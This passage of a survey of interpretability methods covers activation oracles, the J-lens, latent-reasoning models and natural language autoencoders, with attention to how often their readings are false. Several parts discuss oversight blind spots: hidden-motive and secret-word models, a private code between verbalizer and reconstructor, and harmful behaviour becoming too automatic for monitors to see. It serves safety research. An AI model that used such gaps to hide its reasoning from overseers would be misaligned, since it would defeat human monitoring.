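In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations, and trained a language model to do it. Karvonen and colleagues trained similar models on more varied material and called them activation oracles. Each oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment.

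The researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, after scaling v to the same length as h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so the scaling turns v = (0, 2) into (0, 5), and adding that to h gives (3, 9). Starting with v = (0, 200) gives the same result. The scaling lets an oracle accept activations from different layers and sources, but it discards their overall strength. This matters most when v is the difference between two versions of a model, because a trivial difference enters the oracle at the same strength as a large one.

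Training used about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations, a task that required no human labels.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. In another test, a model followed instructions hidden in encoded text, and the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. On three of the study's four main tasks, the oracles equalled or beat every other method, including methods that only prompted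 the model.

The oracles also recovered some facts that models had learned in fine-tuning. The researchers taught models the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 fictional people, then gave them only a name. Oracles for the open models used the resulting activations to answer open-ended questions correctly about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%.

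These results are impressive for a tool that had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but most of the answers were still wrong. The oracle named the secret word correctly only 21% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often answer when their confidence is low, because they were never trained to express uncertainty. An operator who asks an oracle what a model is hiding will probably get an answer even if the model is hiding nothing.

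*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems in both the conversational dataset and the token-prediction task. Its remedies include better conversations, text written by the target model, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injection. According to the paper, these are partial fixes, and the largest gains will probably come from a better way of training without labels. It also notes that oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. In natural language autoencoders, by contrast, a second model has to rebuild the activation from the description.

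### Asking the model itself

The easiest method is to ask the model what it is thinking, but the answer may come from what people have written rather than from the model's internal state. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it adds numbers, drawn from people's explanations of arithmetic. To find out whether self-reports ever depend on a model's internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the report changes.

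In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic steered models towards a concept and asked whether they noticed anything. The models could sometimes detect the steering and name the concept. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with the J-lens. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, it later reported lightning. Across many concepts, it named the right one in most trials.

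In the same experiment, the researchers also tested the model with nothing injected. They wrote the start of its answer, a claim that it had detected a thought, and the most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens also gave "elephant" as a top word while the model was reading the question, so the report probably reflected something in its activations. But the report was still false because nobody had injected a thought, and an operator who believed it would look for an intervention that never happened.

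A model's written output may also omit what its activations contain. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then asked again, but started the model's answer for it by choosing the outcome it had rejected. "BUT" was prominent in the J-lens readings immediately after this opening. However, the model went on to argue for that outcome in 88% of cases and almost never objected in writing.

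### Content the model cannot report

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether some of a model's internal content is specially available for it to report and reason with. They took the idea from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness which holds that the brain shares a small part of its information with many specialised processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts adjusting one's posture, which mostly happens unnoticed, with planning where to shop, which a person can describe. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say the study developed partly in response to their questions.

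The researchers call the reportable part of an activation its J-space component. They build it by combining a small number of J-lens directions, typically no more than 25, to match the activation as closely as possible. The component never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

To test whether this small component affects reasoning, the researchers swapped one J-lens word for another in the middle of a computation. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in its activations, it answered 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt. On 50 questions that needed an unspoken step like this, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

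The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the answer "8", so the exchange could have worked without affecting any intermediate step. The researchers ruled this out by comparing the layers at which the exchanges took effect. Exchanging the intermediate concept worked a median of about 17% earlier in the layers than exchanging the answer, so the model was using the concept before it had computed the answer.

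They also compared the J-space component with the rest of the activation. For 90 questions with an unspoken step, they built a representation of that step without using the J-lens and split it in two. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variation, did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space component fixed, so that the concept could not re-enter it, the rate fell to 6%.

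In another experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations, and the effect depended on the task.

| Task | Answer before the exchange | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
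| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Detected | Detected |

The model clearly still represented the passage as Spanish somewhere, since it continued in Spanish. Its reports and deliberate inferences used the substituted word, while its routine processing used something else. Before the exchange, the J-lens gave "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's appearance in the readings does not establish that the model is using it for the task.

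Sometimes the information was missing from the J-lens readings. When the model continued a text with fixed line widths, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared throughout the readings. Although line length is easy to put into words, the model did not hold it in a form it could report until the question required it.

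Removing the strongest J-lens directions had similarly uneven effects. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school-level math fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Writing out steps seems to replace part of the work the model would otherwise do in its J-space, which fits Dhoot and colleagues' finding that models leave traces when a task requires written calculation.

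The J-lens is most useful to an operator for finding unfamiliar multi-step reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues do not consider it sufficient for monitoring, because a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced enough might become as automatic as breaking lines of text. A model could then carry out that behaviour without any sign of it in the J-lens readings.

Some of the missing content may belong to concepts without a single-token name. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens gives only "black". An extended version covers about 12,700 common words and recovers "blackmail" in full, but it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Even with a complete vocabulary, a list of words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" would not show how the model has connected them.

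Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may tend to use word-like representations because they can act only by producing tokens. If so, models that also generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace. But the J-lens detects only directions associated with tokens, so it could not have found a part of the workspace unrelated to words. In their tests, the remaining activation had little effect, which makes such a part less likely for factual questions with one unspoken step. We can infer little from this about tasks that might depend on shapes or spatial layouts.

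### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing tokens. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues described in 2024, feeds an activation back into the model as its next input instead of turning it into a word. That part of the reasoning leaves no chain of thought to read, so tools for interpreting activations become the main source of evidence about it.

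Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined a related model, Huginn-3.5B, in *Latent Chain-of-Thought*. It has two opening blocks of computation, four blocks that it repeats as often as the user chooses, and two closing blocks, called the coda, that prepare the output. With 16 repetitions, an input passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks before the model produces a token.

The researchers gave Huginn short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer without writing out the steps. They read the activations with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which passes an activation through the model's final blocks before converting it into words. The two lenses often gave unrelated results for the same activation, as in these examples of their top five tokens.

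| Activation taken after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated block | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth repeated block | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The coda lens suggests that Huginn's state at the fourth block still represented numbers, but in a form that the logit lens could not decode, possibly because the block's output goes both to the next repetition and to the coda. Someone using only the logit lens might think the state itself had become strange. Odd words in a reading can be a fault of the lens, which is a separate problem from odd words that a model writes itself.

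Lu and colleagues then looked for step-by-step reasoning. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should reach 6 before 7. The researchers selected 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and tracked how highly the lenses ranked the intermediate and final answers over the 16 repetitions. Both rose quickly in the early repetitions. The final answer generally ranked higher, but in most examples the two briefly swapped places at about the sixth repetition, which could mean that the model was revising its answer.

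For this test, they used the blocks where each lens gave readable results that agreed best with the model's final prediction. That choice could have favoured the final answer over the intermediate one, though the other blocks did not show clear steps either. On GSM8K, Huginn's accuracy rose only from 3.1% with 4 repetitions to 4.9% with 32, but it reached at least 24.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning but did not rule it out, since it could be too subtle or too spread out for their lenses to detect.

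Ordinary models sometimes show such steps clearly. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 first, then 42 at a later layer and 49 only at the end. Separate interventions on the activations confirmed the order. Opus is far more capable than Huginn, which answered only 19% of its sums correctly, so the difference may reflect ability as much as architecture. Computing a separate J-lens for each of Huginn's blocks would show whether better correction changes the result.

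*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step* (2026) applies the logit lens to CODI, another model that reasons in vectors. CODI is given a chain of calculations in which each value depends on the one before, so the researchers know which number should be present at every step. If the right values become readable one after another, the model is probably working through the chain. If a value becomes readable unusually early, the model may be taking a shortcut. An operator trying to read a model's plans would have no such list of correct values to check the readings against.

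## How does a natural language autoencoder describe an activation, and how often is it wrong?

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. In Anthropic's tests, almost two-thirds of the claims about a text's general theme were correct, compared with about a quarter of the claims about names and details.

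To train a translator in the usual way, researchers would need activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody has such a collection. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need one, because it translates each activation into words and back, and researchers can compare the result with the original activation. Similarly, if one person translates a letter into French and another translates it back, we can compare the two versions without knowing any French.

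Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. Chalnev had independently developed nearly the same design in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026). Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed something similar in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens.

### From an activation to words and back

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations the researchers want to read. The first part, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt with a placeholder and an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers put the activation in the placeholder's position, as in Patchscopes. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, using up to about 500 tokens.

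The activation comes from a middle or late layer of the target model, but it enters the verbalizer before the first layer, in place of an ordinary token vector. In the open models, the researchers scale the activation to be much longer than a typical token vector. They suspect that the extra length helps it pass almost unchanged through the early layers to the layers that can interpret it.

The second part, the activation reconstructor, is a shortened copy of the model that stops at the layer the original activation came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt and produces its own activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this activation is the model's state after reading the prompt and the description, rather than a reconstruction of the original. A final step therefore multiplies it by a learned matrix and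 adds a learned vector to estimate the original activation.

In one published example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit many times, and the model then ended the couplet with "a starving rabbit". But the same description also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

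### Measuring the reconstruction

Let h be the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction. The researchers scale both to a length of 1, which discards the activation's overall strength, and measure the squared distance between them. The reconstruction loss L is the average of this distance over many activations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

A loss is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, compares it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

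FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the descriptions helped no more than guessing the average.

Suppose each of a model's activations consists of two numbers, and we test only two activations. One, (1, 0), comes from a passage about Russia, and the other, (0, 1), from a passage about drinks. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

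From the first description, the reconstructor produces (0.96, 0.28), an error of 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. From the second, it produces (0.6, 0.8), an error of 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. The loss is the average, 0.24, and the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52. An acceptable average can include one good reconstruction and one poor one, so an operator who knows an NLA's FVE still doesn't know how well it reconstructed the activation she is reading about.

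### Training the two models

In each training step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch. Both models then learn from the results in different ways.

The reconstructor learns by regression. Its target for each description is the original activation, and training adjusts its weights slightly to bring its estimate closer to that activation.

The verbalizer has no correct description to copy, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a lower reconstruction error. Suppose it writes two descriptions of the drinks activation. "A passage about Russian drinks" leads to the error of 0.40 above, and "a passage about spirits" leads to an error of 0.08. If the reward is the negative of the error, the rewards are −0.40 and −0.08, with an average of −0.24. The second description scored above average, so training makes it more probable and the first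 less probable. The reconstructor is used to score the descriptions and stays fixed during this step.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the error as the reward. They introduced the logarithm to deal with a few very large errors, which no longer occur now that they scale every activation to the same length. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but made the descriptions noticeably better written at the same FVE.

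FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If doubling the training from 1,000 steps to 2,000 added 0.05, adding another 0.05 would take 2,000 more steps, and the next 0.05 would take 4,000. The NLAs in the study finished with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What keeps the descriptions readable

The reconstruction loss doesn't require the verbalizer to write in English, or its words to have any connection to the activation's meaning. If the verbalizer wrote "teapot" for every activation about Russia and the reconstructor learned to respond with (1, 0), the loss would be zero. Similarly, the agents with the boxes earned full reward with "left" and "right" reversed.

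The verbalizer could also score well by copying the text that the target model had just read, since the reconstructor would then go through the same computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some verbatim quotation, but most of the training texts were too long to fit in a description. More generally, Chalnev notes that training rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, whether or not the text describes that state.

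The main safeguard is the warm start, a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. An untrained copy of the target model produces nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never received an activation in place of a token. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though FVE went up.

For the warm start, the researchers cut texts off at random points and saved the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarized each shortened text. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings through the rest of training.

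To get these summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and told it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". They write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They wanted the examples to resemble the descriptions that the verbalizer would later write. But Opus saw only the text, never an activation, so its summaries are guesses about what another model might represent.

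The researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. To limit the problem, they used mostly ordinary text, with about 5% from conversations with earlier Claude models. Ordinary text has no assistant whose motives Opus could speculate about, so the warm start is less likely to introduce guesses about motives. But auditors mostly use NLAs on conversations with an assistant, and they most want to answer questions about its motives.

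One of the texts recounts a purge of officials at the Korean court and breaks off mid-word at "the Annals of the Jos". Opus's summary included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty, the chronicle's formal style, and arrests on 15 November 1519. The verbalizer was then trained to write this summary from a single activation at "Jos".

The second safeguard is a KL penalty that keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it was just after the warm start. As in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, such a penalty slows drift but does not prevent it. It also tends to preserve any flaws the verbalizer learned from the summaries.

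Chalnev's version, for the open model Qwen3-8B, had a different warm start, which used about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations and predicting nearby tokens. Given the activation at "She" in a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles. It kept the structure of the event, a female character giving away a number of objects, but changed the people and objects. This pattern was common, although his tool and Anthropic's started from different examples.

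His descriptions were nevertheless specific enough to identify activations. Chalnev generated descriptions of 1,000 activations and rebuilt an activation from each description. In 95.7% of cases, the rebuilt activation was closer to its original than to any of the other 999. He took this to confirm that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats the result as the earliest evidence that this kind of training can identify an activation without describing it. For example, "Sarah gives away marbles" is false of the story about Alice, but it might still be the best match among 1,000 descriptions.

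### Tests with known answers

Researchers cannot look up the full content of an activation, but they can sometimes predict part of it. If a conversation makes a user's occupation obvious, the model's activations probably represent that occupation, and a good description should mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues created five tests of this kind, in which a separate language model read the NLA's description and tried to answer a question about the text or the target model's behaviour.

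Test scores improved during training for all three models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some gains were small. On a text classification test, the Opus NLA's score rose from 83% after the warm start to 86% at the end. Most of its ability on that test therefore came from imitating Opus 4.5's summaries rather than from reinforcement learning.

The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training but scored highest on four of the five tests. The target models differ too much for a fair comparison, but the result shows that an operator cannot choose between NLAs for different models by FVE alone.

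A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that an NLA provides anything a reader could not get from the text itself.

Other measures were mixed. The descriptions generally agreed with the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the same activations. But those features tend to represent broad concepts, so they can support the claim that a text is about Korean history but not that it names a certain king. Writing quality fell steadily during training, as expected, because the reward didn't measure it.

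### How often the claims are false

Researchers call a fluent but false claim of this kind a confabulation. To find out how common confabulations were, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into separate claims checkable against the text, and judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. Haiku was generally reliable at this but made some mistakes.

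The table uses their examples from a text about Korean historical records. The percentages are Anthropic's, as reported by outside researchers who repeated the training on a smaller model.

| Type of claim | Example | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
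| Specific detail | An alleged quotation from the text | 24% |

Suppose a description makes one claim about the theme, two about names and two about details. At these rates, we would expect 0.64 + 2 × 0.28 + 2 × 0.24 = 1.68 of the five claims to be correct, so a reader who believed the whole description would, on average, be wrong about most of it. Claims about the theme are the most reliable of the three kinds, and 36% of them would still be false.

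Most of the false claims were related to the text. One description of the Korean passage said it referred to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean name for the Joseon dynasty's official annals. The passage was about Korean historical records but did not mention that source. Errors like this are harder to notice than unrelated ones because they seem plausible to someone with general knowledge of the subject.

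These figures measure whether a claim is true of the text, which differs slightly from whether it is true of the activation. A model reading about Korean records might well represent the annals by name, even if the passage never names them. A claim that the text mentions the annals would then be false, but it would reflect something in the activation. A verbalizer could also correctly guess a fact about the text that the activation did not contain. Checking claims against the text cannot detect either case.

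Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results do not cover claims about the model's own thinking. There is no obvious reason to expect an NLA to be more accurate about a model's suspicions than about a passage's contents.

The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore give more weight to repeated claims and to themes, and would trust "rabbit" in the couplet example much more than the white jacket. But repetition is not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations often have similar content and the same verbalizer could misread them all in the same way.

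Outside researchers have found worse results when testing smaller NLAs. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that, for each of the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, more than 75% of the claims were not supported by the text.

### Deleting claims one at a time

If false claims contribute nothing to the reconstruction, researchers could use the reconstructor to detect them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting single claims from descriptions and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose.

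On average, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim that was relevant to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Suppose the full description of the Korean passage gives an error of 0.24. Deleting the claim about Joseon records might raise the error to 0.35, deleting the false claim about the annals might raise it to 0.28, and deleting an unrelated claim about a white jacket might leave it at 0.24. The false claim about the annals helps because it points the reconstructor towards Korean history.

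An operator who kept only the claims that helped the reconstruction would therefore discard the claim about the jacket but keep the one about the annals. The differences were also noisy in individual texts, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

### Looking for a hidden code

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together could learn to hide information in ordinary-looking English using a private code, which is called steganography. The researchers looked for this by paraphrasing the text, as is done to find coded messages in a chain of thought, and measuring whether FVE fell.

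They also shuffled the order of the passages, which would disrupt a code based on position, and translated the descriptions into French, which would disrupt a code based on English spelling or particular English tokens. All three changes lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relied mainly on what the descriptions meant.

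The tests cannot rule out a code based on what the verbalizer chooses to mention. Suppose it mentioned a white jacket whenever an activation represented a joke. A paraphrase or French translation would still mention the jacket, so the reconstructor could still decode the reference to a joke. The trained speaker in Lazaridou and colleagues' game may have done something similar with "Mike has a hat".

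Two other changes did lower FVE substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. One rewrote the description to make it coherent, which removed contradictory claims, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably do not count this as clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove information. But the first result also means that the reconstructor was using material that a careful reader might have discarded as inconsistent. Some of that material may have been true and some false but still useful as a signal, and this test cannot separate the two.

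A more direct test would replace each invented detail with another of the same kind, such as a different garment for the jacket or a different book for the annals. If FVE fell sharply, that would mean the original detail carried information.

The results apply to the amount of training these NLAs received. The researchers think the descriptions would probably degenerate into a code with enough further training, though they have not observed this.

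### Where the false claims come from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning directly encourages confabulation, because the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout that training. They might have expected the rate to fall, since true claims help the reconstruction more than false ones.

A flat rate is fairly weak evidence, because training could remove some false claims while introducing others at the same pace. The pattern may also depend on the model, since confabulation increased with FVE when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models.

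If false claims were already common before reinforcement learning began, the warm start is a likely cause. Opus 4.5 could write "November 15, 1519" because it had read the date, but the activation at "Jos" might represent only a Korean chronicle and a rough period. A verbalizer trained to reproduce Opus 4.5's summaries will learn that a description of a chronicle normally includes a date, and will supply a likely one when it can't recover the real one. The KL penalty then discourages changes to this behavior. This explanation fits the high accuracy on themes and the low accuracy on details, but the flat rate of false claims alone does not establish it.

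The researchers warn that the model's general knowledge can also cause errors, as it can with Patchscopes. If an activation represents a purge at the Korean court in 1519, the verbalizer could add that the king was Jungjong, which is true, even if neither the passage nor the activation included his name. Nobody can trace a given claim back to the part of the activation that produced it, so a reader cannot tell whether a detail like this was in the activation or was inferred.

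### Unprompted descriptions and direct questions

An activation oracle answers a question, whereas an NLA describes whatever its training has led it to mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as an advantage. Asking an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, so an NLA's repeated, unprompted mentions of Russian are stronger evidence.

To compare the two approaches, researchers fine-tuned NLA verbalizers to answer questions. The resulting oracles did better than ones built directly from Opus 4.6, but more NLA training did not consistently improve them. First training the model to reproduce the tokens before an activation was simpler, often worked as well, and took less compute.

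The oracles' scores shifted by up to 10% when the researchers reworded the questions. When asked to explain the target model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a reason to do with memorable brand names. The researchers found such inventions harder to spot than those in NLA descriptions, because the oracle could build its answer around the question.

An NLA is only partly free from prompting, because the warm start trained the verbalizer to mention certain kinds of things. A description has room for only four or five of them. If it does not mention deception, the activation may still contain it.

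### What it costs to run

Training an NLA means fine-tuning two language models and then running reinforcement learning on both. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Training one for a frontier model would cost much more, although an NLA seems to keep working on closely related versions of the model it was trained for.

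Using a natural language autoencoder also takes a lot of computation. At about 500 tokens per description, reading every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of text. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and they rule out reading every token while a model is in training. Sparse autoencoders take little enough computation that they might be able to read every token during training.

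Auditors of long transcripts therefore have to choose which tokens to read, and what they find also depends on the layer the NLA was trained for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two NLAs for a model that Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden motive. The NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms connected with the motive. The one for a layer two-thirds of the way through produced no such terms, but it often mentioned individual habits that resulted from the motive.

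## Does a translation report the model's state or the translator's guess?

A translator that describes an activation in sentences is a language model, so it can produce a convincing description from a few cues. In tests, translators have reported facts that the target model never learned, and one natural language autoencoder rebuilt activations well even though almost all of its claims were false. Translators sometimes detect things that nobody could learn from the input text, but the clearest examples come from models that researchers deliberately altered.

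Suppose a bank's model rejects a 62-year-old's loan application. To find out why, an operator chooses an activation that represents little more than a loan, a rejection and the applicant's age. The translation tool outputs, "The model considers the applicant too old to repay the loan." That may be the model's reason, but it is also the obvious guess, and a language model could have written the same sentence after reading only the application. If the real reason was a missing payslip, the bank will spend time correcting an age bias that the model doesn't have.

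The sentence could reflect the model's processing, the text of the application, or the translator's general knowledge of how banks behave. The operator can read the application herself, so the tool helps her only if it reports the model's processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

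### Answering without the activation

Li and colleagues first checked whether a translation tool could pass the usual tests without access to the target model's activations. They tested Patchscopes and LIT, the trained question-answering model that Pan and colleagues developed for LatentQA. In the main tests, the target and the translator were copies of the same small open model, either Llama or Ministral.

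The questions covered six kinds of fact. For example, the target read a text about the United States, and the tool had to name the country's currency from the target's activations. The researchers then put the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model, which saw the text but no activations. The table gives the average accuracy over the six kinds of question.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
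|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither tool did better on average than a model that only read the text. Patchscopes fell short despite generous scoring. It produced a separate answer for each layer that received the activation, and the researchers marked it correct if any of those answers was right. LIT beat the text-only Llama on two kinds of question, both about athletes, but was 13 points worse at naming the country a dish comes from.

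The tools never saw the text in these tests, so they must have recovered "United States", or something close to it, from the activations. But the translator could have supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge. A high score on such a test therefore shows that the activations preserve the subject of the text, but not whether the target model had retrieved the currency.

The researchers trained Ministral, which comes from a different model family and has different knowledge, to read Llama's activations. This could have helped show whether answers came from Llama's activations or from the translator's own knowledge, but Ministral answered no currency questions correctly and scored at most 20% on any kind of question.

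### Recovering the text first

To find out how much of the input text survives in the activations, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages, with the sole task of rebuilding the text from the activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to a copy of Llama that had no access to the activations.

With an activation for every token of the input, this roundabout method was right 64% of the time on average, the same as LIT. With only one activation, the rebuilt text was much less accurate, and the best version of the method averaged about 30%. Patchscopes averaged 38% with many attempts, but only about 10% when limited to one layer and a single answer. The researchers think the rebuilt text is unlikely to have carried any trace of the target's processing, because training rewarded exact copying.

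*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) calls this shortcut "text inversion". An activation oracle is trained mostly to predict tokens near an activation, so it can answer a question by paraphrasing the nearby text. On safety-relevant tasks, the released oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently invented details when asked for specifics. If asked about the loan, an oracle might reply that the model was weighing the applicant's circumstances, which is true of almost any rejection.

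*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modestly reducing both vagueness and invention by training on data that made text inversion less useful.

### Facts that only one model had learned

A fairer test uses facts that the target model has learned and the translator has not. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game, and trained the target, but not the translator, on their biographies.

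The researchers used three versions of the data. In the first, each person's details matched what a reader might expect from their name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the details among the people. In the third, they also made up the details.

LIT gave the right country 72% of the time when the details matched the names, but only 3% of the time when the details were shuffled. When the tools read activations from the model trained on shuffled details, their answers matched the original details more often than the ones that model had learned. For instance, if a woman named Carmen came from Norway in the shuffled data, a translator relying on her name would still tend to answer Spain. With made-up details, both tools scored zero on every kind of question.

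The design partly explains that zero, because a translator can hardly write the name of a country it has never encountered, even if the activation represents it. The shuffled version is better evidence because its countries were real, and LIT still almost never named the right one.

Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement by training a translator on made-up details and using it to read an ordinary Llama that had never learned them. An accurate tool would have scored zero, because the details weren't in the target model. Instead, LIT gave the person's supposed favourite food 45% of the time, and Patchscopes gave the favourite board game 50% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck accounts for some of these scores. But even a lucky guess named something the researchers had invented, which only the translator had learned about.

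An operator could easily miss this kind of error, because whenever an answer happened to match the biographies, someone checking it would have thought the tool was working.

When both models had learned the same made-up facts, the tools' accuracy ranged from 15% to 47%. LIT did about as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to answer one fixed question by weighting the numbers in an activation. The probe's modest score suggests the activations held little of this information in an easily readable form, which may explain part of the tools' failure.

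The study used small models, and LIT had narrower training than later translators. Karvonen and colleagues report that activation oracles can uncover secret knowledge that a target model learned in fine-tuning. Translators can therefore sometimes report facts they have not learned themselves, but not reliably enough for an operator to trust a single answer.

### When a translator works out the answer itself

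A translator can also reason about what it recovers. In *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev points out that a translator may recover the start of a calculation and finish it itself. If the description of an activation at "4 * 7 =" includes 28, a reader cannot tell whether the target or the translator computed the answer.

His own tool made a different error when he tested it on sums like this. It gave the exact answer for 46% of the sums with one-digit answers and none of the 50 with two-digit answers. It mostly wrote numbers such as 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the sum. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit of every two-digit answer. The activation therefore already contained part of the answer, and the tool replaced it with a guess, unless the probe had learned to work out that digit from the two numbers in the sum.

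Probes beat the tool's descriptions on all six of Chalnev's classification tasks. The gap was widest for identifying a text's language, where a probe was right 99.5% of the time and the tool 50.7%, no better than chance. The tool had been trained only on English text, and its accuracy rose to 78.5% when multilingual text was included in training. If a description doesn't mention something, the translator may never have learned to describe it.

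Chalnev recommends a probe when the question is known in advance, such as whether a text is in Russian. But a probe requires labelled examples, and it won't reveal a possibility nobody thought to ask about.

### Starting an NLA from odd or false descriptions

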